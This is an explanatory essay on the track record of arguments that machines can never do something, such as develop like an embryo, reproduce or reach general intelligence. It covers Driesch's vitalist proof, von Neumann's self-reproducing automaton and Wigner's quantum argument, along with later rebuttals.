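# The track record of arguments that machines can never do something

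## What it means to say a machine can never do something

For about four centuries, people have argued that machines can never do certain things that living or thinking beings do, such as grow from an egg, reproduce, hold a conversation, have an original idea or understand a proof. Philosophers, physicians, embryologists and mathematicians have all made such arguments. In each case the conclusion is that no machine of some stated kind could ever do the thing, however much time, money or ingenuity people spend on it. An argument with that conclusion is called an in-principle argument, or impossibility argument.

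People still argue that machines can never do certain things. In October 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defended the claim that artificial general intelligence, a machine matching the general intelligence of human beings, is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. The older arguments mostly concern life rather than thought. Rapaport (2022), a computer scientist who argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that it will, compares the two. In his view, people could not see how living matter could come from lifeless chemicals, much as many now cannot see how thinking could come from shuffling symbols. Whether this similarity should count against present-day arguments depends on what the older ones claimed and on how they failed, if they did.

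### Not yet, not this way, never

"A machine cannot do this" sometimes means only "not yet". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, whose survey of what computers can do is long out of date, rated computers as middling players of the board game Go, below the best humans. It described the programs of the day and did not imply that later ones couldn't do better. In 2022, Rapaport listed Go among the games that programs win.

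A stronger claim is that a machine can never do something by a particular method. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill rests on a largely unconscious grasp of situations, which no programmer could capture in explicit logical rules. Rapaport grants that Dreyfus may have been right about explicit rules. But neural networks, which learn from examples, arguably now behave in the way Dreyfus thought impossible for a computer.

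"Never by any machine" is a stronger claim still. For example, no computer program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Faster chips and better programmers cannot change this. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed judging machines by typed conversation with a human interrogator, Turing (1950) explicitly asked a question about all possible machines: "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", rather than whether the computers then available would.

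It is easy to slide from one of these to another. Rapaport describes a common pattern in which an author lists the hard things a machine would have to do, shows that none of the known methods is adequate, and concludes that the job is impossible. The missing premise is that there can be no other methods. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, a physicist could have surveyed the known mathematics and concluded in the same way that nobody would ever understand planetary motion.

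The same argument can sometimes be read in several ways. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections to conscious digital computers into those that leave the possibility open, those that make it unlikely in practice, and those that rule it out. The paper points to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. The argument could be aimed at the rule-following programs of its time or at computation of any kind. Similarly, complaints that current algorithms lack something essential can be read as evidence that every digital approach will fail or as guidance toward one that will work.

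### What a machine does and what it is

Arguments about machines also differ in whether anyone could observe the thing they say a machine lacks. Capability claims are about what a machine can be seen to do, while claims about inner nature are about what it is or has, such as understanding or consciousness, however it behaves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "behavioral disabilities", which any competent observer could check, from "subjective disabilities", which would be apparent only to the machine itself, if to anyone.

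A claim that a machine can never do something may concern both its capabilities and its inner nature. Turing quotes a 1949 lecture by the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Writing a sonnet is a capability that anyone can check by reading the result, and computers now produce sonnets on request. Whether a machine writes because of felt emotion is a question about its inner nature, which a better sonnet does not settle.

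Only a claim about what a machine can do, as opposed to whether it is conscious, predicts anything observable. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system, illustrates the difference clearly. Campero and colleagues explain that under this theory a network in which signals run only forward has no consciousness, yet such a network can reproduce any mapping from inputs to outputs. Someone who accepts the theory can therefore deny that a computer is conscious and still expect it to do everything a conscious being does.

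A claim about a machine's inner nature yields a prediction if its author adds that some ability depends on that inner nature. One objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that without feelings, a machine's abilities may remain separate and never combine into general intelligence. This prediction can be checked, but if the abilities did combine, a defender could still maintain that general intelligence requires feelings by conceding that the machine has them.

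### The parts of an impossibility argument

An in-principle argument has three parts: a property of the activity, a limit on machines, and a premise linking the limit to the activity. Landgrebe and Smith's argument can be divided this way.

- The property is that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, in a technical sense that includes constant exchange with its surroundings and no stable set of possible states.
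- The limit is that computers execute algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
- The link is that reproducing the behaviour of such a system takes an adequate model of the system as a whole.

To support the link, they observe that even partial disturbances, as in intoxication, impair the brain's functioning. This seems to support only the weaker claim that a brain needs all of its own processes to work properly. A different device might not need those processes. Rapaport objected to the same step in an earlier version of the argument, replying that even if nobody can model the complex system, getting intelligence out of a computer might not require such a model.

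An argument that machines can never match the human mind can fail even when it rests on a proven limit. For any given digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are yes-or-no questions that it will either answer wrongly or never answer. Some people conclude that the human mind surpasses every machine. Turing replied that the limit on machines is established, but that people had merely stated, without proof, that the human intellect is free of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if humans are free of it, someone must still show that this freedom is essential to human-level performance in general. Otherwise, the limit might make little difference to how well a machine performs.

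### Which machine?

An impossibility argument covers only the kind of machine its author had in mind, and the machines people have in mind have changed a good deal. René Descartes, writing in the 1630s, was thinking of clockwork, whose motion follows from the shape and position of its weights and wheels. He argued, quite reasonably for clocks, that such a device needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, so no device could hold enough arrangements to cope with all the occurrences of life.

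A stored-program computer holds its instructions in the same store as its data, so an operator changes what it does by changing the contents of the store rather than the wheels or circuits. Turing pointed out that one such machine, given enough storage and speed, can imitate any machine that moves in jumps between a finite number of definite states. He suspected that most everyday scepticism was a generalisation from the machines people had seen, which were ugly, built for one purpose and useless for anything slightly different. He attributed many of those limitations to small storage. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits, and he guessed that playing his conversation game well would take no more than a billion.

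A training procedure adjusts a network's connections until its outputs are correct, so nobody writes out the rules that produce the behaviour. Rapaport notes that the programmers typically do not fully understand the patterns the network has found. Turing had anticipated machines of this kind. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, and he wanted his definition of "machine" to include devices whose builders could not explain how they worked. An argument that depends on somebody writing down the rules does not apply to such a network, but an argument about what any digital computer can compute still does, because the network runs on one.

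The outer limit of what counts as a machine is harder to define. Turing would have liked to allow every engineering technique, but then a person reared from a single skin cell might count as a thinking machine, so he restricted the question to digital computers. Other authors restrict it without quite noticing. Campero and colleagues observe that if consciousness required analog processing, with continuously varying physical quantities, strictly digital machines could not be conscious, but hardware modelled on nerve tissue might still be.

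### How such arguments end

There are six outcomes to keep apart, since only one of them shows that a machine can do the thing.

- Somebody does it. This is refutation by construction, and it works even if nobody can say where the argument went wrong. Rapaport cites Dreyfus's claim in 1965 that computers would not play chess well; in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.
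- Somebody finds a false premise. The argument then collapses, but its conclusion may still be true. The stored-program computer disposed of Descartes's premise that each action needs its own arrangement of parts, long before any computer could hold a decent conversation.
- Critics narrow the argument to one method, as happened to Dreyfus's case against explicit rules. Something true survives, though less than its author wanted.
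- Somebody proves it. The result about programs that stop, known as the halting problem, is the standard example.
- The claim stays unsettled, neither refuted nor proved. Landgrebe and Smith's thesis belongs here for now.
- The claim is not testable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines an android that behaves exactly like a feeling person and has the same functional organisation inside. No observation could establish that it feels nothing.

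The halting proof, outlined here, establishes a real "never". If a program H could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input, a programmer could use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist. The proof does not depend on known methods or the current state of engineering.

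Rapaport concludes from cases like this that writing a program that computes something shows that it is computable, but failing to find one never shows that it is not. He also holds that only a mathematical or logical proof would be a legitimate argument against the eventual success of AI. That standard is right for computability, but it looks too strict for "never" in general, because people have good reason to reject perpetual-motion machines on the basis of physical law. An argument from the facts of nature could in principle also rule out a machine that performs some living or thinking activity, and many opponents of mechanism in biology believed they had such an argument.

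### Mechanism and vitalism

Mechanism is the view that living things work by the same physical and chemical processes as everything else. Bechtel and Richardson (1998), in *Vitalism*, trace its modern form to Descartes, who held that animals and the human body are automata that differ from artificial devices only in complexity. He exempted the rational soul, which he thought matter could not produce. Vitalism, which developed in opposition to mechanism, is the view that living things depend on a force, agent or law not found in lifeless matter. Its defenders argued that matter alone could not explain movement, perception, development or life. If physics and chemistry cannot account for what a living body does, then no machine that runs on physics and chemistry alone can do it either.

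*The forces of life and the causes of death* quotes the French anatomist Xavier Bichat (1771–1802), who defined life as "the sum of the functions which resist death". He divided the body into twenty-one kinds of tissue and credited them with two vital properties, sensibility and contractility, which he treated, like gravity, as basic to matter. According to Bechtel and Richardson, he did so because living tissue behaves irregularly and maintains itself against physical and chemical processes that would otherwise destroy it. The link between these observations and his conclusion is again the doubtful step, since an organised whole may withstand a process that would destroy its parts separately. Bichat set a limit on science as much as on engineering, because he denied that a deterministic physiology was possible. François Magendie and Claude Bernard, who were trying to create one, had to direct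 many of their arguments against him.

Some vital forces were much more modest than this. In 1842, fourteen years after the synthesis of urea that textbooks often credit with ending vitalism, the chemist Justus Liebig opened *Organic Chemistry Applied to Physiology and Pathology* with a force that lies at rest in the egg and the seed until impregnation, air and moisture set it in motion. Yet he compared this force to gravity, treated it as a property that matter displays when its particles come together in a certain arrangement, and used it to explain how the body regulates its chemical reactions. The chemist Jacob Berzelius denied in 1836 that living matter had any special force of its own, but he made an exception for the production of organic form, which seemed to defy chemistry. Development remained the vitalists' strongest case up to Hans Driesch, the embryologist who argued around 1900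 that no machine could develop as an embryo does. Bechtel and Richardson think that vitalists were in many cases right that the mechanistic explanations of their own day did not work. Better mechanistic explanations later replaced the vitalists' proposals.

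## Driesch's proof that no machine could develop like an embryo

In the 1880s the leading mechanical explanation of development came from two German biologists, August Weismann and Wilhelm Roux. They supposed that the nucleus of a fertilised egg contains a structure with a component for every part of the future body. As the egg divides, this structure splits up, and each cell receives only the portion its descendants will need. The first division might separate the right half of the body from the left, for example. Biologists came to call this the mosaic theory, and Driesch's argument that no machine could develop like an embryo began as a test of it.

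### The frog and the sea urchin

In 1888 Roux took frog eggs that had just divided into two cells and tried to kill one cell of each pair. According to Kearl, in *Contributions to the Development of the Embryo*, Roux's first attempts with a fine needle failed because the eggs either died or developed normally. He then heated the needle and held it in longer. Most of the eggs died, but Bechtel and Richardson report that in about 20 per cent of cases the other cell survived and grew into half an embryo. Roux concluded that each cell develops independently, from what is inside it.

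Driesch repeated the experiment in 1891 on sea urchins, whose cells separate when shaken, so no dead cell had to stay attached to the living one. According to Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, Driesch shook about a hundred two-celled embryos at a time for five minutes, and each batch yielded only about ten separated cells. He collected about fifty, and thirty of them survived the first few divisions.

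At first the results agreed with Roux's. Each isolated cell divided as if its partner were still there, producing eight cells arranged like half of a normal sixteen-cell embryo. These went on to form an open half-sphere. On the evening of the first day, its edges began to bend together, and the next morning a small but complete hollow sphere was swimming about. Driesch still expected to find half a gut the following day, but he found a complete one, and then a small but complete larva. In a memoir quoted in Holstein's *Von der Entwicklungsbiologie zum Neovitalismus* (2025), he recalled suspecting a mistake until many careful repetitions had given the same result.

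A second experiment gave even stronger evidence against the mosaic theory. The textbook supplement *Squeezing the Conditions of Specification* explains that if material in the nucleus fixes what a cell becomes, changing how the nuclei are distributed should deform the animal. Driesch pressed eggs between glass plates, so that the first eight cells lay in one flat sheet instead of two tiers of four. Nearly every nucleus now had different neighbours than usual, but the larvae were normal.

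Roux replied that each cell also carries a reserve of nuclear material, which takes over after an injury. Driesch compared the amended theory to "a pyramid stood on its point", because it piled one hypothesis on another to explain his own simple results. And if every cell holds enough to build the whole animal, dividing the parts unequally among cells no longer explains why they differ.

Roux had observed his half-embryos correctly. The American zoologist Thomas Hunt Morgan later killed one of two frog cells in the same way, and the other cell formed a half embryo if he left the egg alone and a whole one if he turned it over. In 1910 Jesse McClendon obtained Driesch's result with frogs. A cell that forms half an animal in one situation can therefore form a whole one in another, which contradicted the mosaic theory.

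### Driesch's own machine

Before turning to vitalism, Driesch published a mechanical theory in 1894 to replace Roux's. *On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism* (Bolduc, 2023) reconstructs it. In this theory, every nucleus contains the full set of materials for development. Cells in different places receive different chemical and mechanical stimuli, and a cell responds only when a stimulus passes a threshold. The response releases particular substances from the nucleus, and these alter what the cell will respond to next. Holstein, a developmental biologist, thinks that in their theoretical work Driesch and his friend Curt Herbst were well ahead of Hans Spemann, whose experiments on newts later won a Nobel Prize.

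The theory needed fixed points from which the stimuli could come, and Driesch relied mainly on the poles of the egg. In 1895 he cut sea urchin embryos across the equator at the stage when they have a gut. Each half had lost a pole, but both healed into small, complete embryos with the front, middle and back of the gut in the right proportions. Each piece had acquired new reference points suited to its new size, and Driesch could not see how any physical arrangement could do that. He abandoned the theory in 1899 and declared himself a vitalist. Bolduc concludes, convincingly, that his vitalism resulted from the failure of his mechanical models and did not contribute to it.

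### The proof

Driesch gave the fullest version of his argument in the Gifford Lectures at Aberdeen in 1907. He defined a machine as any specific arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a specific effect, which covers much more than clocks and steam engines. He also refused to count improbability as proof, since he wanted to know "not what is improbable but what is not possible". The body's ability to make a matching antibody against almost any foreign protein seemed to him nearly impossible to explain mechanically, but he did not claim this as a proof because he could not show that a mechanical explanation was absurd.

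The argument concerns what he called harmonious-equipotential systems. They are equipotential because any part can take on any role, and harmonious because the parts still produce one well-proportioned whole. The early sea urchin embryo is one example. Another is the stem of *Tubularia*, a small relative of the sea anemone, which can form a new head wherever someone cuts it. Driesch summed up the behaviour of such systems in a formula:

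fate of a part = f(s, l, E)

Here s is the size of the piece that remains, l is the part's position in it, and E is whatever stays constant and makes the result a sea urchin of normal proportions. In the proof, Driesch tries to find out what E is.

Driesch first excluded outside stimuli, because nothing in the surroundings determines which part of the embryo becomes gut and which becomes skin. He then excluded a complex chemical that directs development by breaking down. A newt can regrow the same leg several times, and it was unclear where a fresh supply of the chemical would come from once the first had broken down. The bones of a foot also have different shapes, although they all consist of the same material. That left a machine inside the embryo, which he excluded as follows.

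1. Any portion of the system, above a certain size, can form the whole.
2. If a machine is responsible, every such portion must contain the complete machine.
3. The portions overlap. An experimenter can move the cut very slightly, or take a slightly larger or smaller piece, and the new piece must contain the complete machine as well.
4. Any given bit of tissue therefore belongs to a great many machines, and has to serve as a different component in each.
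5. The result would be a machine "which is the same in all its parts". Driesch called this absurd, because a machine with a definite structure in three dimensions "cannot remain itself if you remove parts of it".

Since E was not a stimulus, a chemical or a machine, Driesch concluded that it was an elementary factor in nature, as basic as anything in physics. He named it entelechy, Aristotle's word for something that has its end within itself. He held that it had no location and was not a form of energy. Weber, in *Hans Drieschs Argumente für den Vitalismus*, explains that entelechy was supposed to work by holding back chemical reactions and releasing them at the right moment, without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. Philosophers later objected that the idea predicts nothing, but Driesch's argument against machines could be sound even if they are right.

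### Where it fails

Driesch openly said that he was reasoning by elimination. He thought natural science could not argue in any other way, because when everything known fails to explain a new fact, science has to introduce something new. But such an argument can go wrong if its list of alternatives is incomplete, and the surveys of known methods that Rapaport criticised have the same weakness.

Weber finds the logic valid, or easily repaired, but faults the premises. One of them overstates the experiments. Driesch wrote as if an embryo could be cut anywhere, into pieces of any size, but embryos consist of cells, and a piece without at least one intact and still adaptable cell forms nothing. Driesch also knew that when he cut an embryo across its equator at the hollow-sphere stage, the upper half usually stopped developing. These limits weaken the version of the argument that involves endlessly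 many overlapping machines. They do not show that a machine could develop like an embryo, though, because the ability of half an embryo to form a whole one still needs explaining.

The more serious fault is the premise that no machine survives being cut up. Driesch meant that physics and chemistry rule out such a machine, not just that it would be hard to build. He cannot have meant the premise as a definition, since then he would have shown only that "machine" is the wrong word for an embryo. He therefore needed a law of nature that forbids such a machine, and Weber finds none in his work. Weber thinks Driesch generalised from the rigid machines he knew, such as the phonograph, which no longer works once it is sawn in half. Driesch also argued that no system can become more varied through its own workings alone, but he offered this as a truth of reason, without physical evidence, and his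 own theory of 1894 had assumed the opposite.

One of Driesch's illustrations comes close to the answer. He compared the cells that build the larval skeleton to workmen building a bridge, each able to do every job, who still finish the bridge if some of them fall ill. He doubted that anyone would call such a thing a machine. But if every workman has a copy of the plans and knows where he is standing, the crew can finish without any particular one of them and without a mysterious foreman.

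### Twelve cells in a line

Driesch's list leaves out the possibility that every cell carries the full instructions and uses signals to determine which of them to follow. The British biologist Wolpert (1969), in *Positional information and the spatial pattern of cellular differentiation*, proposed that a general mechanism of this kind turns genetic information into spatial patterns. A cell first acquires a value that depends on its position, then interprets that value according to its genes. He illustrated the problem with the French flag, asking how a row of cells, each able to turn blue, white or red, can always produce three equal bands, regardless of how many cells there are or which ones are removed.

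Suppose that twelve identical cells lie in a line, and a signal falls evenly from 1 at the left end to 0 at the right end. All the cells follow the same rules. A cell turns blue if the signal there is above 2/3, white if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and red if it is below 1/3. The first four cells turn blue, the next four white and the last four red.

Suppose the line is cut and only the left six cells remain. If they kept their old readings, they would form four blue cells, two white and no red, a fragment of the pattern much like Roux's half-embryo. But if the cut end becomes a new right-hand end with the value 0, the signal falls from 1 to 0 over six cells. Their readings are then about 0.92, 0.75, 0.58, 0.42, 0.25 and 0.08, which gives two blue cells, two white and two red. Any other six neighbouring cells would form the same pattern if their end values were reset to 1 and 0.

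The sixth cell tests the step that Driesch found absurd. In the full line it reads about 0.54 and turns white. As the last cell of the piece running from cell 1 to cell 6, it reads 0.08 and turns red. As the first cell of the piece running from cell 6 to cell 11, it reads 0.92 and turns blue. It belongs to many overlapping pieces and plays a different part in each, as Driesch said it must. His "very strange sort of machine" is a fair description of an embryo, but it involves no absurdity, because every cell has the same instructions and the differences come from the signal.

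Driesch considered something like this in a footnote to the lectures, where he wrote that a stimulus might start at each cut end of a *Tubularia* stem and weaken on its way inward. He objected that stimuli differing only in strength could hardly produce distinct structures, although thresholds allowed exactly this in his own earlier theory. His second objection, which is much better, was that if the two ends act independently, each will produce a structure of normal size, and a short piece will have no room for the middle.

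Driesch was right about signals that reach a fixed distance. If one end always turned four cells blue and the other always turned four cells red, a line of twelve would have four white cells left over, and a line of six would have none. A signal that spreads from a single source and breaks down as it goes behaves roughly like this. Its strength at distance x is e^(−x/λ), where λ is a fixed length, so it falls to a threshold T at a distance of λ ln(1/T) from the source, however long the line is.

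The signal in the twelve-cell example is different because its value at every point depends on both ends. At distance x along a line of length L, its strength is 1 − x/L, which reaches 2/3 at L/3, so halving the line halves the blue band. Wolpert (2011), in *Positional information and patterning revisited*, notes that diffusion produces this straight-line gradient when a source at one end and a sink at the other hold the concentrations fixed. Diffusion is ordinary physics, so a device that worked this way would count as a machine by Driesch's definition, and it would still work after losing half its parts.

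### How real embryos restore and rescale a pattern

The example does not explain how the cut end acquires the right value, which is the problem Driesch could not solve in the 1890s. The freshwater polyp *Hydra* has one solution. Wolpert describes two signals that spread down the body from the head. One gives cells their position and the capacity to form a head, and the other prevents them from using that capacity. Cutting off the head removes the source of the inhibition, so a new head can form and send out both signals again without any part of the animal having to identify what is missing.

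There is also good evidence that cells acquire positional information and interpret it by separate processes. If the gene *Antennapedia* is active in a patch of cells in a fruit fly's developing antenna, those cells form leg instead. The part of the leg they form depends on their position, so cells at the tip form a claw. Wolpert takes this to mean that the antenna and the leg use the same positional values and that the genes determine how a cell interprets them.

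How a pattern adjusts to the size of the embryo was less clear when he reviewed the field in 2011. Most models of these signals did not account for it, but several proposals did. In one, different molecules spread from opposite ends and cells respond to the ratio between them. In another, by Danny Ben-Zvi and Naama Barkai, a second molecule, the "expander", helps the main signal to spread, while the main signal shuts off production of the expander. In a large embryo the main signal is at first too weak at the far end to stop production, so the expander accumulates and the gradient stretches. In a small embryo the signal reaches the far end sooner and production stops, so the gradient stays short. Ben-Zvi and Barkai also proposed a more elaborate scheme for the frog *Xenopus*, in which one of the signalling molecules represses its own production and in effect serves as a measure of the embryo's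 size.

Wolpert doubted that diffusion alone is reliable enough to set up the gradients, and he found no good evidence for their quantitative details. These doubts matter for explaining how a sea urchin develops, but they lend little support to Driesch's proof. Driesch claimed that no physical mechanism could work even in principle, so one coherent candidate is enough to refute him.

### What Driesch had right

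The experiments did refute the machine they were aimed at. If development worked by dividing a plan among the cells, a cell separated at the two-cell stage could not form a whole larva, and an embryo with scrambled nuclei could not form a normal one. Driesch's formula has also lasted, since the fate of a cell in such an embryo does depend on its position and on the size of the whole. Bolduc shows that biologists went on treating this as a central problem of development for much of the twentieth century. The American zoologist Charles Child presented his theory of metabolic gradients as the only plausible mechanical alternative to entelechy. Spemann also took up the problem, and his student Hilde Mangold moved a small piece of tissue from one newt embryo to another, where it caused the surrounding cells to form a second embryo. Spemann took this tissue to be a physical structure that could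 organise the cells around it, and so do what Driesch had assigned to entelechy. Wolpert counted Driesch among his predecessors.

Driesch also had a better excuse than most for concluding that no machine could explain development, since he had looked hard for another mechanism and had found a real difficulty with the obvious candidate. For every cell to carry the full instructions, something must copy them at every division, and Driesch argued in his second proof that no machine could be divided hundreds of times and remain whole.

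## Arguments that machines cannot reproduce themselves

Driesch's argument that no machine could survive hundreds of divisions was a technical version of an older complaint, that machines do not have offspring. The French writer Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle made this complaint in a 1683 letter, against Descartes's view that animals are machines. He wrote that a male and a female dog-machine placed side by side will eventually produce a third little machine, but two watches can lie together all their lives "without ever producing a third watch". *Animals and Machines*, a history of the idea, quotes the letter and casts doubt on a better-known story, in which Queen Christina of Sweden told Descartes that she had never seen her watch give birth to baby watches. The earliest version of the story it identifies dates from 1924.

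Immanuel Kant, in section 65 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), turned Fontenelle's observation about watches into a claim about machines. He wrote that one wheel of a watch does not produce another wheel, and that a watch certainly does not produce other watches by organising other matter. It also does not replace its missing parts or repair itself. Kant attributed this to a machine having only the power to move things, while an organism also has a formative power, which it passes on to materials that lack it. But he does not explain in that section why a device that can move things could not move them into the shape of another device.

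Some writers were willing to imagine machines that reproduced themselves. In 1769 Denis Diderot imagined a living harpsichord that gave birth to little harpsichords. In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley described a watch containing a mould, files and other tools with which it made another watch. He accepted for the sake of argument that such a watch could exist, and denied only that it would remove the need for a designer.

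### A machine that contains its own plans

The mathematician John von Neumann set out a more precise form of the objection in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951). On this argument, a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of its product and the equipment to read and follow that description. It should therefore be more complicated than what it builds, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Yet organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated ones.

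Self-reproduction seems to lead to an infinite regress. A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a complete description of itself. If the description is one of the machine's parts, it has to include a description of the description, which has to include another, and so on.

Von Neumann's solution was a machine floating in a reservoir full of loose parts. He thought about a dozen kinds of part would be enough, such as girders, switches, muscle-like parts that contract, and devices that weld parts together or cut them apart. None of these can reproduce. The machine itself has four components:

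- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies
- a copier, which duplicates any description without carrying it out
- a controller, which switches the other two on and off
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller, encoded in a chain of parts that works like a punched tape.

The controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller from the description, leaving an empty slot for a description. It then has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the slot and releases the new machine, which is a complete copy of the original.

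There is no regress, because the description does not have to describe itself. The machine uses it once as instructions and once as an object to copy, and the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it. Von Neumann added that the design is not circular either. The first three components work with any description, so an engineer can finish designing them before writing their description.

An ordinary sentence can do the same thing:

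Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the same instruction, even though the quoted words contain no description of the whole. Those words form the first half of the result when written without quotation marks and the second half when copied with them.

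The design also addresses the objection that machines can make only machines simpler than themselves. A constructor can build something larger than itself if it is given a long enough description. If the description includes plans for another device, the machine builds that device as well as a copy of itself. An accidental change in the plans for the constructor usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change in the plans for the other device passes to later generations, so such machines could evolve. Von Neumann still thought the objection was probably right for machines below some minimum level of complexity.

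Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, and the copying of it to the duplication of genetic material, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had supposed in 1944 that chromosomes contain both the plan of an organism and the means of carrying it out. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's correction that the code contains "only a description of the executive function, not the function itself".

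Fontenelle and Kant were right about watches, but Kant was wrong to generalise, because a suitable arrangement of ordinary parts can organise other parts into a machine like itself. Von Neumann's design does not do everything on Kant's list, though. *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the same history, explains that he left out fuel and energy, and that his basic machine cannot repair itself. He worked out the details only for an artificial world, a grid of squares that change state according to simple rules. The machine and its description needed about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time, and nobody ran even a simplified version until 1995.

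Because the model describes a grid of squares rather than matter, it leaves open whether real physics allows self-reproduction, as Marletto (2015) points out in *Constructor theory of life*. In 1961 Eugene Wigner, a leading quantum physicist, published a calculation suggesting that physics does not allow it.

### Wigner's count of equations

Wigner was baffled that some structures, given food, produce more structures identical to themselves. Pati, in *Replication and Evolution of Quantum Species*, sets out how he put this into the language of quantum mechanics. An organism in a state ψ meets food in a state w, and the outcome is two organisms in the state ψ and some waste in a state r:

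U(ψ ⊗ w) = ψ ⊗ ψ ⊗ r

Here ⊗ means "together with", and U is the change the laws of physics produce in the combined system in the time available. A quantum state is a list of complex numbers, one for each of the system's basic configurations. If the organism's list has N entries and the waste's has R, the food's has N × R, since the food has to turn into the second organism and the waste.

Wigner took U as given and asked whether any choice of ψ, w and r would satisfy the equation. All N × N × R entries of the outcome have to match, and each is a complex number made of two real ones, so there are 2N²R equations. The entries of ψ, r and w give 2(N + R + NR) unknowns. If N and R are both 10, there are 2,000 equations and 240 unknowns. If both are 1,000, there are two billion equations and about two million unknowns. For anything as complicated as an organism, the equations vastly outnumber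 the unknowns.

A system with more equations than unknowns can still have a solution if the equations are related to one another. The equations x + y = 2 and x − y = 0 give x = 1 and y = 1. A third equation with randomly chosen numbers would almost certainly be false for those values, but x + 2y = 3 is true.

Wigner assumed that the Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that determines how a quantum system changes, was a random matrix apart from a required symmetry. Von Neumann had used a similar assumption to derive the second law of thermodynamics. Under Wigner's assumption, the probability that a self-reproducing state exists is zero. Wigner acknowledged that the derivation was not rigorous. He also considered the more realistic case in which many different states count as the same kind of organism. Marletto explains that, even then, the proportion of interactions that would copy the organism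 approaches zero as those states become a smaller fraction of all possible states.

Organisms do reproduce, so Wigner concluded that quantum mechanics would have to be modified by what he and the physicist Walter Elsasser called biotonic laws before it could apply to life. He was writing about physics, but his argument would cover machines too. If known physics makes self-reproduction infinitely unlikely, nobody should expect to build a self-reproducing machine that relies on known physics.

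### What the random matrix leaves out

The mathematician Bronowski (1970), in *New Concepts in the Evolution of Complexity*, objected that the random matrix begs the question because it ignores all relations between its elements, and any mechanism of cell division would consist of such relations.

The physicist Fong (1966), in *Does Quantum Mechanics Exclude Life?*, had already pointed to one. A DNA molecule has two strands that serve as templates for each other. Strand A assembles a matching strand B from the surrounding chemicals, and B assembles a new A. To find the probability that A produces another A, Fong multiplied the probability that A makes B by the probability that B makes A, and added up the results for every possible B. If the interactions were random and each probability were one in a million, each possible B would contribute only one in a trillion. But for the strand that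 matches A, both probabilities are close to 1. If each is 0.9, that strand alone contributes 0.81.

The high probability of reproduction comes from base pairing, a specific fact of chemistry that a random matrix would almost never include. Fong thought the crucial feature was the intermediate strand, which he likened to the negative a photographer makes to copy a picture. That seems wrong, because an intermediate does not help if the interactions are random, as the one-in-a-trillion figure shows. Fong also mentions a simpler counterexample from the physicist Mario Ageno. Neutrons multiply exponentially when they split nuclei that release more neutrons, and nobody thinks this requires new laws.

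Wigner's equations also demand perfect copies. Bronowski noted that counting equations can show at most that copying is not certain to succeed. The count does not apply to a process that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and he thought few organisms did even that well. Fong observed that many changes to a gene leave its protein working, so many slightly different copies would work.

The no-cloning theorem, published in 1982, is a genuine impossibility result on a related question. It establishes that no device can copy every quantum state. Suppose a device correctly copies the states 0 and 1. Quantum laws are linear, so its effect on a combination of the two (a superposition) follows from its effect on each. The device therefore produces a superposition of "both 0" and "both 1", not two separate copies of the original. Pati explains that the theorem still allows perfect copying of states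 that are completely distinct. Heredity seems to need only this, because a cell copies a sequence of four distinguishable bases and need not reproduce the exact quantum state of its parent.

Marletto's answer is more general than Fong's, which depends on DNA. She points out that Wigner's reasoning would rule out every specialised construction process, not only self-reproduction. Very few of the interactions that mathematics allows would turn raw materials into a car, yet car factories do not need special laws of nature. An unusual interaction can consist of simple, general-purpose steps in an order set by a recipe. The recipe then contains the design, so the laws of physics need not contain it.

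To show that quantum theory permits this, Marletto constructed a quantum version of von Neumann's machine. Its recipe is a row of two-state units. The machine copies the recipe onto a blank row using a standard operation that flips a unit from 0 to 1 if the corresponding unit of the recipe is 1, so the recipe 1011 turns 0000 into 1011. Further operations, which depend on the recipe, build the rest of the machine. This construction refutes the claim that quantum mechanics forbids accurate self-reproduction, but it doesn't show how often life will arise. Marletto attributes the recipe's origin to natural selection, starting with molecules such as short strands of RNA that copy themselves too crudely to need any design.

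### Why the structure of DNA did not stop the proof

Wigner published eight years after Watson and Crick. He cited the most relevant discoveries, their work and von Neumann's lecture, but his method could not take them into account. He treated the interactions inside an organism as random because he had no detailed knowledge of them. This assumption is reasonable for a gas, which settles into equilibrium under almost any forces between its molecules, but poor for copying, which depends on exactly which molecules attract each other. Base pairing was already a strong candidate for the copying mechanism when he wrote.

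Many quantum physicists had also expected life to require new laws. *Quantum Mechanics and the Origin of Life* quotes Schrödinger's 1944 suggestion that scientists should be prepared to find "a new kind of physical law" at work in organisms, and mentions similar remarks by Niels Bohr. *The Physics of Symbols* lists Wigner, Elsasser and Robert Rosen among a minority who still considered physical laws incomplete or inapplicable in their present form, despite the success of molecular biology. Rosen argued that organisms cannot be simulated.

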